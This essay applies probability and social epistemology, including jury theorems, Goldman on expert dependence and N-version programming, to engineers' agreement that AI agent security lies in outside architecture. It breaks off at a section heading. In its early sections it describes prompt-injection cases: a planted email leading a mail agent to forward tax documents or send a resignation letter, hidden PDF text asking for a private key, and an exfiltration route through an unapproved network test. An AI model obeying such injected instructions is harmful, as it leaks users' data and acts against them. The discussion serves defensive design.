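# What independent agreement among engineers does and does not show about truth

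## The claim about AI agents and the argument from agreement

When several people reach the same conclusion without consulting one another, their agreement is a form of evidence that the conclusion is true. In court, for example, one witness may well err, but twenty who tell the same story seem much less likely to. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) starts from this intuition but adds that if most members of a group blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than the leader.

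Engineers also treat agreement as evidence about designs. When teams at different companies settle on the same technique, commentators take that as a reason to trust it. Probability theory gives the conditions under which this inference is sound. Philosophers who work in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another, ask whether real groups meet those conditions.

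In 2025 and 2026, many security engineers came to believe that an AI agent's security boundary is the architecture around the model, not the model itself, and some of them cited their own agreement as evidence. Whether the view is true is a separate question from how much their agreement supports it. Tests and incidents can provide evidence for or against the view regardless of how many engineers hold it, and their agreement could be nearly worthless as evidence even if the view is right.

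### An agent that reads mail and can send it

A language model produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending mail or running code. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread mail. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to read the message to summarise it. If it follows the instruction, the attacker receives the documents, having needed only the user's email address.

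The example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI trained a language model to find such attacks. One attack it found starts with a planted email. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

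Older software has a related weakness that engineers know how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for language models. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of tokens, the word fragments in which it handles text, with no separate place for instructions, and predicts the next token.

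Defenders can work on the model or on what surrounds it. A model-level defence is training, prompting or filtering meant to make the model itself refuse harmful instructions. Developers train models to prioritise the user's instructions over anything in a document that looks like an instruction, they mark which part of the input is the document, and they run detectors over incoming text. OpenAI retrains its agent against the attacks its automated attacker finds.

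An outside control is a limit enforced by ordinary software outside the model, such as a permission check, a network block or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). For the mail agent, the mail program could refuse to send anything to an address that isn't in the user's contacts. David C recommends a more general rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email cannot send mail from the user's account, because the stranger cannot.

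Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes measures in the model, which shape what an agent tends to do, from measures in its environment, which limit what it can reach. The contacts rule applies however persuasive the email is. Its drawback is that it also applies when the user really does want to write to someone new.

### Three readings of the view

People who hold the industry view state it in ways that mean different things. In *Agentic Loops and Agent Graphs*, published by the login and authorisation software company Auth0, Carla Urrea Stabile writes that the damage from a successful injection is "almost entirely determined by your architecture, not the model". NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* compares guidance that steers an agent with infrastructure that limits it, and concludes that "both are necessary; only one is authoritative". A reader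 could accept NVIDIA's statement and reject Auth0's. It helps to separate three claims of increasing strength and to state the facts that would refute each.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency claim | Model-level defences alone do not stop a determined attacker. | A model without outside controls that holds against skilled attackers who know its defences and can keep trying. |
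| Outside-control claim | Every consequential agent needs at least one outside control. | A consequential agent that runs at acceptable risk with no outside control, or one whose risk no such control would lower. |
| Architecture-only claim | Security rests on the architecture, and the model's own dispositions are no part of the boundary. | Two agents behind identical controls, one of which does far more harm because its model behaves differently. |

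Companies that put great effort into model-level defences support the insufficiency claim. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic concludes that protection in the model layer "can't stand alone". Because the claim is about determined attackers, it is compatible with a defence that turns away nearly every casual attempt. A low failure rate against a fixed list of known attacks would therefore not refute it.

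The outside-control claim follows from the insufficiency claim only with two more premises, that the remaining risk is too large to accept and that some outside control would reduce it. The owner of a low-stakes agent might deny the first premise. Another option is not to build the agent. David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

The claim covers every consequential agent, so one counterexample would refute it. But a defender could always dismiss a counterexample by calling that agent inconsequential, so "consequential" needs a definition fixed in advance. A reasonable definition is that an agent is consequential if a wrong action by it could cause serious harm that its owner cannot undo. The mail agent meets this definition, though an agent that summarises public web pages for a careful reader usually would not.

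The second premise, that an outside control would help, also has hard cases. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives the example "Is this email phishing?" Ordinary code cannot check the answer against a fixed format, so the model has to make the judgment. The designer can limit the consequences by keeping actions reversible and sending the larger ones to a person for review.

The architecture-only claim is much harder to defend. The contacts rule would not stop the resignation letter, because the chief executive is in the user's contacts. A stricter rule could stop it, such as requiring the user's approval for all outgoing mail. But the agent will nearly always still be permitted to take some action that does harm at the wrong moment, and the outcome then depends on the model's behaviour.

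Several people who favour strong outside controls accept this. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) recommends designing system-level and model-level defences together. It argues that with good system design, the model no longer has to resist all malicious text in every setting, only to be reliable on narrow sub-tasks with structured inputs. That is easier, but it still depends on the model. Anthropic adds that where controls on the environment are missing, the model layer "has to pick up the slack". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable.

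A defender of the architecture-only claim can make it true by definition. NVIDIA's teams define the security boundary by the paths to outside effects that the agent cannot bypass, so a model's dispositions cannot be part of it. This definition is sensible, but if the claim is true by definition, neither experiments nor agreement among engineers can add to its support. To be a claim about the world, it has to be about harm, namely that the model's behavior makes no difference to security once the architecture is right.

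The outside controls also have to work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and five other institutions, describes what this requires. The researchers treat the model as untrusted and place enforcement in a trusted computing base, meaning the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. For an agent, these include the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and a reference monitor, which is the program that permits or refuses each request. Every request has to pass through the monitor, and the agent must be unable to tamper with it. The policy also has to capture what the user meant, and the researchers call checking this an open problem.

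In one of their cases, a coding agent asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it allowed a routine network test to run without approval. Even that small gap could let an injected instruction send secrets out through the test. The same researchers hold that efforts to make models robust are "insufficient on their own" for security, though they grant that a robust model reduces the burden on everything else. They make the outside-control claim but not the stronger architecture-only claim.

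### A careful statement of the strong position

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, give a more exact version in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They argue that training alone cannot guarantee that a model keeps commands and data apart, and that deterministic enforcement outside the model is therefore necessary. They also argue that the design they propose is sufficient for a limited purpose.

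They call the purpose of their design authorisation security, meaning that no action the policy forbids takes place. They distinguish this from overall safety, which would also cover harm done through permitted actions. They say plainly that their design does not stop someone with permission to send email from sending a harmful one. So their position resembles the architecture-only claim only within authorisation security. The resignation letter is outside that scope if the policy permits mail to the chief executive.

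The impossibility claim is stated as a theorem with two conditions. The first is that trusted instructions and untrusted material reach the model in a single stream of tokens. The second is that the system decides which parts are commands using only the content of that stream and the model's own computation, without any tag of origin verified by a trusted component outside the model. According to the theorem, an attacker could then write some text that leads the model to treat untrusted material as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The proof is a sketch based on the idea that any cue the model has learned to associate with real instructions is made of text, which an attacker can also write.

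Their remedy is a gate, a program containing no language model that checks each action the model proposes against the policy. The model can only propose actions from a finite list, and a trusted adapter carries out the ones that pass. In their example, a PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email the user's private login key to the attacker. Even if the text fools the model completely and it proposes the email, the gate blocks it because the key carries a "confidential" label that nobody has lifted. If the gate is correct and every action goes through it, no output from the model can bring about a forbidden action. That is close to true by definition, but the design has a practical benefit, because people can inspect and test a small program far more thoroughly than a large model.

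The impossibility theorem proves less than its place in the argument suggests, because "non-zero probability" is a very low bar. A model that samples its words at random gives some tiny probability to almost any output, with or without an attacker. Someone guessing a 128-bit encryption key also has a non-zero probability of success, and nobody rejects encryption for that reason. Bhattarai and Vu note that the theorem does not mean every deployment will be compromised, or that model-level defences never help. To conclude from the theorem that outside enforcement is necessary, they rely on the standard that "probabilistic compliance is not security", which a reader may accept or reject.

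They have a better argument for the standard than the theorem. An attacker chooses the input and can search for one that works, so a 5% success rate is not reassuring when one success is enough to leak a credential. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly attackers succeed in practice, which has to be measured.

They also argue that better alignment, meaning training that brings a model's behaviour into line with what people intend, will not remove the problem. In their view, even a perfectly aligned model cannot check where text came from, because its input does not contain that information. They take most seriously the objection that nobody can design a gate that recognises every unsafe action. They concede this and claim only that a gate can enforce the policies people write down.

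### From agreement to truth

Unlike the reasoning so far, the argument from agreement relies on how many supporters a claim has. Dumbris (2026), in *Three Independent Bodies, One Architecture*, gives an unusually explicit version on the website of MCPProxy, a software project that controls which tools an agent may use. He compares three documents on agent security, one each from an American analyst firm, an international community of security volunteers and a Singaporean regulator. He reads all three as requiring that an agent have no access to a tool until someone approves it. The bodies "did not coordinate", he writes, and "The convergence is what makes the conclusion load-bearing."

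The newsletter Resilient Cyber makes a similar argument about coding agents. It says that every major platform "independently arrived" at one pattern, in which a program intercepts each action before it happens, and that "the signal is unmistakable" when the enterprise market has converged on it too. Both writers have a stake in the conclusion, though that does not make them wrong. MCPProxy had already built the design Dumbris describes, and the newsletter's author works for a company that offers such controls.

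Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Many people or organisations hold the claim.
2. They did not coordinate.
3. Therefore the claim is probably true.

The conclusion does not follow, because these people might have agreed on the claim even if it were false. The argument needs a further premise, between steps 2 and 3, that they probably would not have agreed in that case.

Most of Dumbris's evidence for independence concerns step 2. The documents cite no shared draft, and their authors wrote for different audiences and went through different review processes. This makes copying less likely, but the authors may still have drawn on the same ideas. Dumbris himself remarks that refusing access by default is the principle behind firewalls and much of the network security built between 1990 and 2010. A security professional of any nationality would have learned it.

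The research literature also has a common source. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) base their case on design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, including least privilege (give each component only the access it needs) and complete mediation (check every access). Bhattarai and Vu cite the same 1975 paper for their claim of necessity. The two groups may never have communicated, but both are right if the principles suit agents and wrong if they don't.

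People who reached a view without consulting one another are uncoordinated. Independence is a stronger condition, and stating it takes a little probability.

### Likelihood ratios and independence

Bayes' rule is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim correspond to a probability of 75%. In this form the rule is:

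odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change how probable the claim is. The argument from agreement lacks a premise about how probable the agreement would be if the claim were false. If a security firm would recommend outside controls whether or not they worked, its recommendation has a ratio of 1, however expert its staff.

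To combine several opinions one has to know how they depend on each other. Witnesses are independent when, once it is fixed whether the claim is true, what one says does not change the probability of what another says. In symbols, for a claim C and two witnesses who say yes:

P(both say yes | C) = P(first says yes | C) × P(second says yes | C)

The same equation has to hold when C is false. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this state-conditional independence. The condition must hold the truth fixed because the truth influences all competent people's opinions and so makes them correlate. That influence is why their agreement can be informative. Independence fails when anything else makes their opinions correlate.

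A common cause is something that would make several people agree whether or not the claim is true. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunshine that makes jurors think better of a defendant. Even given that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit makes it more probable that the sun is out, and hence that the next juror will acquit. Their votes are therefore not independent, even though the jurors have not spoken to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a "tempting mistake" to believe that votes are independent because no voter influences another. Its examples of common causes include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that affect everyone's judgment.

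### Ten engineers

Suppose ten engineers assess a technical claim, and all ten endorse it. Each engineer endorses true claims 70% of the time and false claims 30% of the time.

If the endorsements are independent, their probabilities multiply. The probability of ten endorsements is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, if the claim is true, and 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0000059, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, about 4,800, so someone who began at even odds should now be about 99.98% sure that the claim is true.

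Now add a doubt. There is a 20% chance that all ten are repeating one source, perhaps a textbook or a well-known talk, and the source is itself right 70% of the time. Otherwise they are independent as before. Each way of reaching ten endorsements contributes its share:

| How the ten came to agree | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Independently (80% chance) | 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.0226 | 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.0000047 |
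| By repeating one source (20% chance) | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Total | 0.1626 | 0.0600 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.1626 / 0.0600, or about 2.7, which raises even odds to a probability of 73%. A single engineer's opinion gives a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a probability of 70%. Agreement among ten engineers is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one engineer's opinion when there is a one-in-five chance that the ten share a source.

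The ratio falls so sharply because of the right-hand column. Ten independent engineers almost never endorse the same false claim, but when they share a source and it is wrong, all ten endorse its mistake. Nearly all the probability of unanimous error therefore comes from the possibility of a shared source, even though that possibility was unlikely to begin with. Cutting the chance of a shared source to 1% raises the ratio only to about 12, far below 4,800.

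Unanimity is also a clue to how the agreement arose. Ten independent engineers with this record would all endorse a true claim less than 3% of the time, since usually two or three would get it wrong. If the claim is initially as likely to be true as false, endorsement by all ten raises the probability of a shared source from 20% to about 90%. These figures are invented, and real engineers are rarely either fully independent or merely repeating a shared source. But in general, perfect agreement on a question that individuals often get wrong should make an observer look for a common cause.

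The classic result on the value of numbers, the jury theorem of the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, depends on the same condition. Published in 1785, it concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as an odd-numbered group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% in a group of eleven. Without independence, this improvement is no longer guaranteed. If a million voters all repeat one source, their majority is right only as often as the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the theorem's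 promise of near-infallible large groups untenable for this kind of reason. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List attribute the failure to shared evidence. The theorem requires each juror to have separate evidence of the truth, but courtroom juries and many expert panels rely on one body of evidence, which may mislead every member.

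## When another agreeing expert adds evidence

If a listener has heard one expert endorse a claim, how much more confident should she become when a second expert endorses it too? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, raises this question for a layperson who cannot judge a technical matter herself and wonders whether to side with the larger group of experts. Most of the later dispute starts from his answer.

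### The guru's followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A layperson who hears the guru and then a thousand followers has still heard only one opinion. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but their agreement adds no evidence because they would agree with him even when he was wrong.

Let H be the claim, X the first expert and Y the second. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements is a product of two factors:

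[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

The left-hand factor is the ratio for X alone, so whatever Y adds must come from the right-hand one. For a blind follower both of its probabilities are 1, and the factor is 1. Goldman points out that the follower need not be blind. Someone who repeats the guru's view 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing if the percentage is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if

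P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) > P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)

In words, Y has to be more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

This requires less than full independence. Y might run a separate experiment without consulting X, or might listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Suppose X endorses 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, like the ten engineers earlier, and Y reviews X's work, agreeing with 90% of X's correct endorsements and 50% of the mistaken ones. X's ratio is 2.3, and Y's review multiplies it by 1.8, for a total of 4.2. Two fully independent engineers like X would give 5.4. A critical reviewer therefore adds considerable evidence, even though she began from X's reasoning.

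When experts split into camps, a layperson has to weigh how reliable each camp's members are and how much they depend on one another. A small camp can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman would not side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on a few opinion leaders.

John Pollock, another epistemologist, suggested to Goldman a way to defend head-counting. If the layperson knows of no link between two experts, she may presume that there is none and count them separately until she learns otherwise. That default seems fair for strangers, but it is of little use for engineers, whose common textbooks, conferences and standards are public knowledge.

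### Followers who choose or check

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that a dependent opinion is not always worthless, that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The guru example leaves out how the followers came to follow the guru. If a patient accepts everything her cardiologist tells her but chose the cardiologist with great care, her trust is evidence about the cardiologist.

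Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Half the experts in a field are good and give the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other half guess. An endorsement from an unknown expert has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A follower who cannot assess the claim, but is a decent judge of people, repeats the verdicts of 80% of the good experts and 20% of the guessers, and ignores the rest. If the expert endorses the claim and the follower repeats it, the ratio roughly doubles to 0.41/0.09, or about 4.6, even though the follower has not examined the claim.

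Goldman's inequality still holds here. The follower repeats 59% of the true endorsements and only 30% of the false ones, because most false endorsements come from guessers. So Coady's objection refutes the blanket verdict on followers but not the probability condition. However many good followers an expert attracts, the ratio cannot rise above 9, the ratio for an expert known to be good.

In 2013 Jennifer Lackey went further and rejected the idea that dependence makes opinions count for less among equals. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the other, but Chad has copied Beth. Lackey thinks it matters how he copied. She describes a thoughtful copier as "exercising agency in her reliance on a source of information", which means judging the source's reliability and watching for signs of error. If Chad checked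 Beth's answer, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement gives an onlooker some evidence. If he merely parroted her, he was reasoning badly and was never her equal. Either way, Lackey says, the onlooker can reach the right verdict without any principle about dependence.

Barnett accepts much of what she says about the cases but rejects her conclusion. Suppose that Chad would catch and correct half of Beth's mistakes. He is twice as likely to end up agreeing with her when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that her answer is right. If he would always leave her answer as it was, his agreement adds no evidence. Barnett also separates Chad's judgement that Beth is reliable from his copying of her answer. An onlooker who already knows that Chad considers Beth reliable learns nothing more when he copies her. The onlooker would have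 had the same reason to trust Beth if Chad had been ill and missed the exam.

The same distinction applies to organisations. If a company adopts a security standard because its staff trust the body that wrote it, the adoption is evidence about that body, but nobody has examined the standard a second time.

In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three reliable friends, who work separately, for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may well be more reliable than any of the three, but someone who already knows their answers gains no further evidence from hers. An analyst firm that surveys practitioners and publishes the prevailing view is in much the same position.

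### Strangers who use the same method

Barnett's strongest example involves no copying. In it, millions of people sex chickens by watching how they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may have discovered it separately and never met. If they all judge a chicken male, an onlooker should be 90% confident that it is male, the same as if only one of them had judged it, because whenever the method fails, it fails for everybody. If Dawn uses a different method that is also 90% reliable and judges the chicken female, the onlooker should consider male and female equally likely.

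Barnett concludes that opinion B depends completely on opinion A when someone who learned A could have predicted B with certainty. Chad, who copies blindly, and the chicken-sexers both meet this criterion, though only Chad's opinion was caused by someone else's. The chicken-sexers have what engineers might call a shared blind spot, an error that many people make separately because the problem or their training leads them all to it.

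Common causes, such as the sunshine that softened the jurors, make strangers' opinions dependent in the same way. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that if nobody's opinion influences anyone else's, the opinions are independent once every common cause is held fixed. They therefore define a group's problem as the truth together with the shared circumstances. A problem is easy if its circumstances make each person more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if they mislead people. In one of their examples, a team of doctors must judge whether a woman is pregnant after a test gives a rare false negative. Even if the doctors all reason well from the result, most of them will be wrong.

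Suppose each person is right with some probability above one half on easy problems, and wrong with that same probability on hard ones. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy, rather than certainty. The table gives the figures for people who are right 70% of the time on easy problems.

| Size of group | Majority right if every problem is easy | Majority right if 80% of problems are easy |
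|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| Very large | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

In the right-hand column, the likelihood ratio is only 0.8/0.2, or 4, even when a million people all endorse the claim. Adding more people of the same kind cannot raise it, and neither can making them better at easy problems. A second group that uses different evidence or methods might raise it, because what misleads the first group may not mislead the second.

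A large group can do worse than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that their result depends on hard problems being as misleading as easy ones are helpful. If instead 60% of problems are easy, with each person right 99% of the time, and each person is right 49% of the time on the rest, one person is right on 79% of all problems. A majority vote of a very large group is right on only 60%, because the 49% who are right on the hard problems are narrowly outvoted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes later jury theorems of this kind, including some in which a finite and possibly small group does best.

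### When knowledge explains a consensus

An observer of a real profession rarely has probabilities like these. Miller's test in *When is consensus knowledge based?* is easier to apply. He accepts an agreement as evidence when the best explanation for it is that the group knows the answer. Luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front may explain the agreement better.

Miller retells a real case of a united front, a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus and hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they believed the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

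Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. Each is a matter of degree.

Social calibration requires that the parties mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence. The consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo does not meet this requirement. According to the account Miller cites, delegates could all sign it because terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" were left open to different interpretations. Agreement on the slogan that an agent's security lies in its architecture could fail in the same way, because some people who repeat it mean the outside-control claim and others mean the architecture-only claim.

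For apparent consilience of evidence, several kinds of evidence must seem to support the view, and the group must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Some researchers blamed bacteria, but they had low status in the field, and an influential 1954 paper had seemed to refute them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies earned more from acid treatments that patients took for years than from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

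Miller uses the ulcer case against the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who had argued that a large, uncoerced group whose members share no bias is unlikely to agree unless it has knowledge. Deference to a senior scientist, a theory about acidity and a commercial interest were different influences, but they all favoured the same mistake. Miller also does not accept that such an alignment must break down in large groups. If each of 100 researchers is 95% likely to accept a claim for whatever reason, all 100 will agree less than 1% of the time, but at least 90 will agree almost 99% of the time, which most people would call a consensus.

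Social diversity requires that the people who agree differ in background and interests. Miller imagines that epidemiologists and chemists have separately found, from varied evidence, that passive smoking is harmless. We then learn that tobacco companies paid for every study, directly or indirectly. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Miller would want to see the same conclusion from researchers without such ties. He also favours diversity in general, because it guards against influences that nobody has thought of.

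He presents his conditions partly as a correction to Goldman, whom he reads as requiring causal independence. That requirement would mean that discussion among experts makes their agreement less valuable as evidence, even though discussion often improves their conclusions. The criticism applies to a simple rule that experts should work apart, but not to Goldman's inequality. A group can satisfy the inequality by arguing, provided its members would have changed their minds had the claim been false.

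A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be correct, and the people who share it may have excellent reasons for it. But an outsider has to examine those reasons, because the agreement gives no additional support.

### Honest researchers and selective funding

Miller's tobacco example leaves open whether the companies corrupted anyone. In 2017 the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner built a model in which nobody needs to be corrupt. Researchers compare two treatments, see one another's results and revise their opinions. They use different methods, and some happen to make a company's product look better than it is. The company finds the researchers who already use those methods and pays for more of their work, so their results make up a larger share of what the field reads. Because the field rewards productivity, newcomers also tend to take up the methods of the best-funded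 researchers.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly company funding can spread a method. Suppose half the laboratories in a field use a method that favours the company's product, and its funding lets each of them publish three times as many studies as each of the others. They then produce 75% of the studies. If each new generation of laboratories adopts methods in proportion to published studies, and the funding continues, the share of laboratories using the favourable method rises to 75%, then 90%, then 96%, even though every researcher reports exactly what they found.

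The history behind the model concerns drugs that doctors gave patients after heart attacks. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, so they looked effective in studies that measured those. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs raised the death rate.

Philosophers have since looked for remedies. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) study the same selection effect with a reinforcement learning model and consider allocating research money at random, which would stop a company from exploiting the variety of methods in a field. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, observes that regulation already gives some protection. Rules about the evidence a drug needs before it reaches the market narrow the range of methods, which leaves industry less to select from. Patents have the opposite effect, because they can give a company the money to do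 the selecting.

These proposals are in some tension with Miller's preference for diversity, because a sponsor could not choose between methods in a field that had only one. But such a field would also have the chicken-sexers' problem. Diversity protects a field only as long as funding does not reduce that diversity, so an observer who finds widespread agreement should ask who used to work differently and whether they are still funded to do so. Similarly, in security engineering, a company that sells outside controls might hire engineers who already favour them and pay for their talks and papers. The field would then appear to be converging even though no engineer had changed their mind.

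### When separate sources support a claim less

Miller's consilience condition relies on what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the principle that, other things equal, evidence supports a claim more strongly when it comes from more diverse sources. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions in which a hypothesis gains more support from repeated reports by a single instrument than from reports by several independent ones.

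The result depends on how the model treats unreliable instruments. With probability r an instrument is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it works like a weighted coin and says yes with probability a, whatever the truth is. Suppose there are two positive reports, and for simplicity that the instruments test the claim directly. The likelihood ratios are:

One instrument, used twice: 1 + r / [(1 − r)a²]

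Two separate instruments: (1 + r / [(1 − r)a])²

The single instrument gives stronger support exactly when (1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than one half. This requires both r and a to be low, which means that the sources are probably unreliable and that an unreliable source seldom gives a positive report.

Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (r = 0.2), and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random 20% of the time (a = 0.2). Two positive reports from one instrument then give a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while two from separate instruments give about 5.1. The single instrument gives the higher ratio because its two reports are stronger evidence that it is reliable. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time. Starting from even odds on the claim, two positive reports raise the probability that the single instrument is reliable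 from 20% to 76%. With separate instruments, that probability rises to only 46% for each. If r is 0.6 instead, there is less doubt about reliability to begin with, and separate instruments give the higher ratio, about 72 against 38.5.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare repeating tests with other ways of getting support from unreliable instruments, such as calibrating them or finding theoretical reasons to trust them. Checking an engineer's track record on questions with known answers would be a form of calibration.

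Critics have focused on the weighted coin. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaces it with systematic bias, where an unreliable source gives the same answer every time. If r stays at 0.2 and a fifth of the unreliable sources always answer yes, asking one source twice gives a ratio of 2.25, the same as asking it once. Asking two separate sources still gives about 5.1, so varied evidence is again stronger.

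The thesis recovers only in part, because exceptions return once Claveau allows sources to be partly independent. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later Bayesian study, finds that these exceptions can arise however likely the sources are to be reliable. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes stress that the results depend heavily on how a model represents unreliability. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, reliable instruments make occasional random errors, and biased ones lean in one direction without always giving the same answer. The thesis still fails in this model, but over a much smaller range of cases. A long run of identical reports can also look too good to be true, which cannot happen in the weighted-coin model.

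For engineers, systematic bias is usually a more realistic assumption than random error. If an engineer is wrong about a design, asking her again will usually produce the same answer. Asking someone from another company helps only if that person would make different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether separate teams make different mistakes by having them write programs to the same specification and comparing where the programs failed.

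## Separately written programs that failed on the same inputs

N-version programming is a way of protecting software against programmers' mistakes. Several teams, working separately, each write a complete program to the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the idea with a colleague in the late 1970s as a software counterpart to the spare components that engineers build into hardware.

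Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand. They lose a correct majority only when at least two fail on the same input, which happens on about three inputs in a million if their failures are independent. Engineers relied on similar reasoning in the 1980s, when railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, ran on two programs and turned red if the two disagreed.

The vote uses agreement among programmers who worked separately as evidence that an output is right. This case is unusually good for study because researchers can compare every output with the correct answer and count how often the programmers were wrong on the same input.

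### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson did this on a large scale in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, all in advanced computer science classes, to write one program each. Most had only a few months of work experience, though a few had worked as programmers for years.

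The specification described a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes as points on a plane and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers by rules supplied with the input and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that another research group had run into when using the same problem.

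They told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any textbook, as separate companies would. A program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Each program got a different set, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results per input, and it failed on an input if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

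The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

However, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail together under independence. Their figures imply about 127 such inputs in the million, but there were 1,255. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of these, three failed on 343, and eight of the 27 failed on two. Under independence, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11, so the observed number was 100 standard deviations too high, well past the 2.33 that Knight and Leveson had set as the threshold for rejecting independence.

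Voting still reduced failures. The failure counts imply that, averaged over every possible trio of the 27 programs, a majority fails on about 37 inputs in a million, roughly a nineteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

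### The mistakes the programmers shared

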